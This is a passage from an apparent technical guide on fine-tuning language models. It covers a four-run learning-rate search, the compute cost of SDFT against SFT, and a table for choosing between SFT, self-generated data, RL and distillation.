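On all three real tasks, the search needed four runs instead of 21. It found the best setting for science and tool use, but its setting for law had 2.7 points less utility than the best one. The best learning rate for law was 5 × 10⁻⁵, which the search never tried, evidently because it moved to lower rates after its first run. If the model from the chosen run has learned too little, one more run at a higher rate is a sensible check.

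Utility also gives a point of accuracy on the new task the same weight as a point of average earlier ability. That average can hide a large drop in refusals, so a developer who cares about safety should set a separate limit on that drop.

### Which data to use

Joshi and colleagues estimate that SDFT takes about 1.9 times as much computation to train as SFT, or 1.3 times when testing the models is included. Four SFT training runs therefore take about as much computation as two SDFT runs, and SDFT also has to be tuned. This makes well-tuned SFT the sensible starting point in most cases.

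| What the developer has | Try first | When to use self-generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Plain SFT, with learning rate and batch size tuned for gain and retention | Try SDFT if every rate that teaches the task does too much damage, and the model performs well with a demonstration in its prompt |
| A program that checks answers | SFT at a low rate on correct answers, if they already exist | Without such answers, train on the model's own correct ones and resample each epoch. Use RL if the gain is still too small |
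| A stronger teacher whose token probabilities are available | Forward KL on the teacher's answers, at a low rate | Use on-policy distillation if real tasks will be harder than the training tasks. Combine it with the reverse KL if the student shouldn't copy the teacher's style |
| A small computing budget | Plain SFT with batches of 16, the four-run search and three benchmarks | Only if none of the four runs is good enough |
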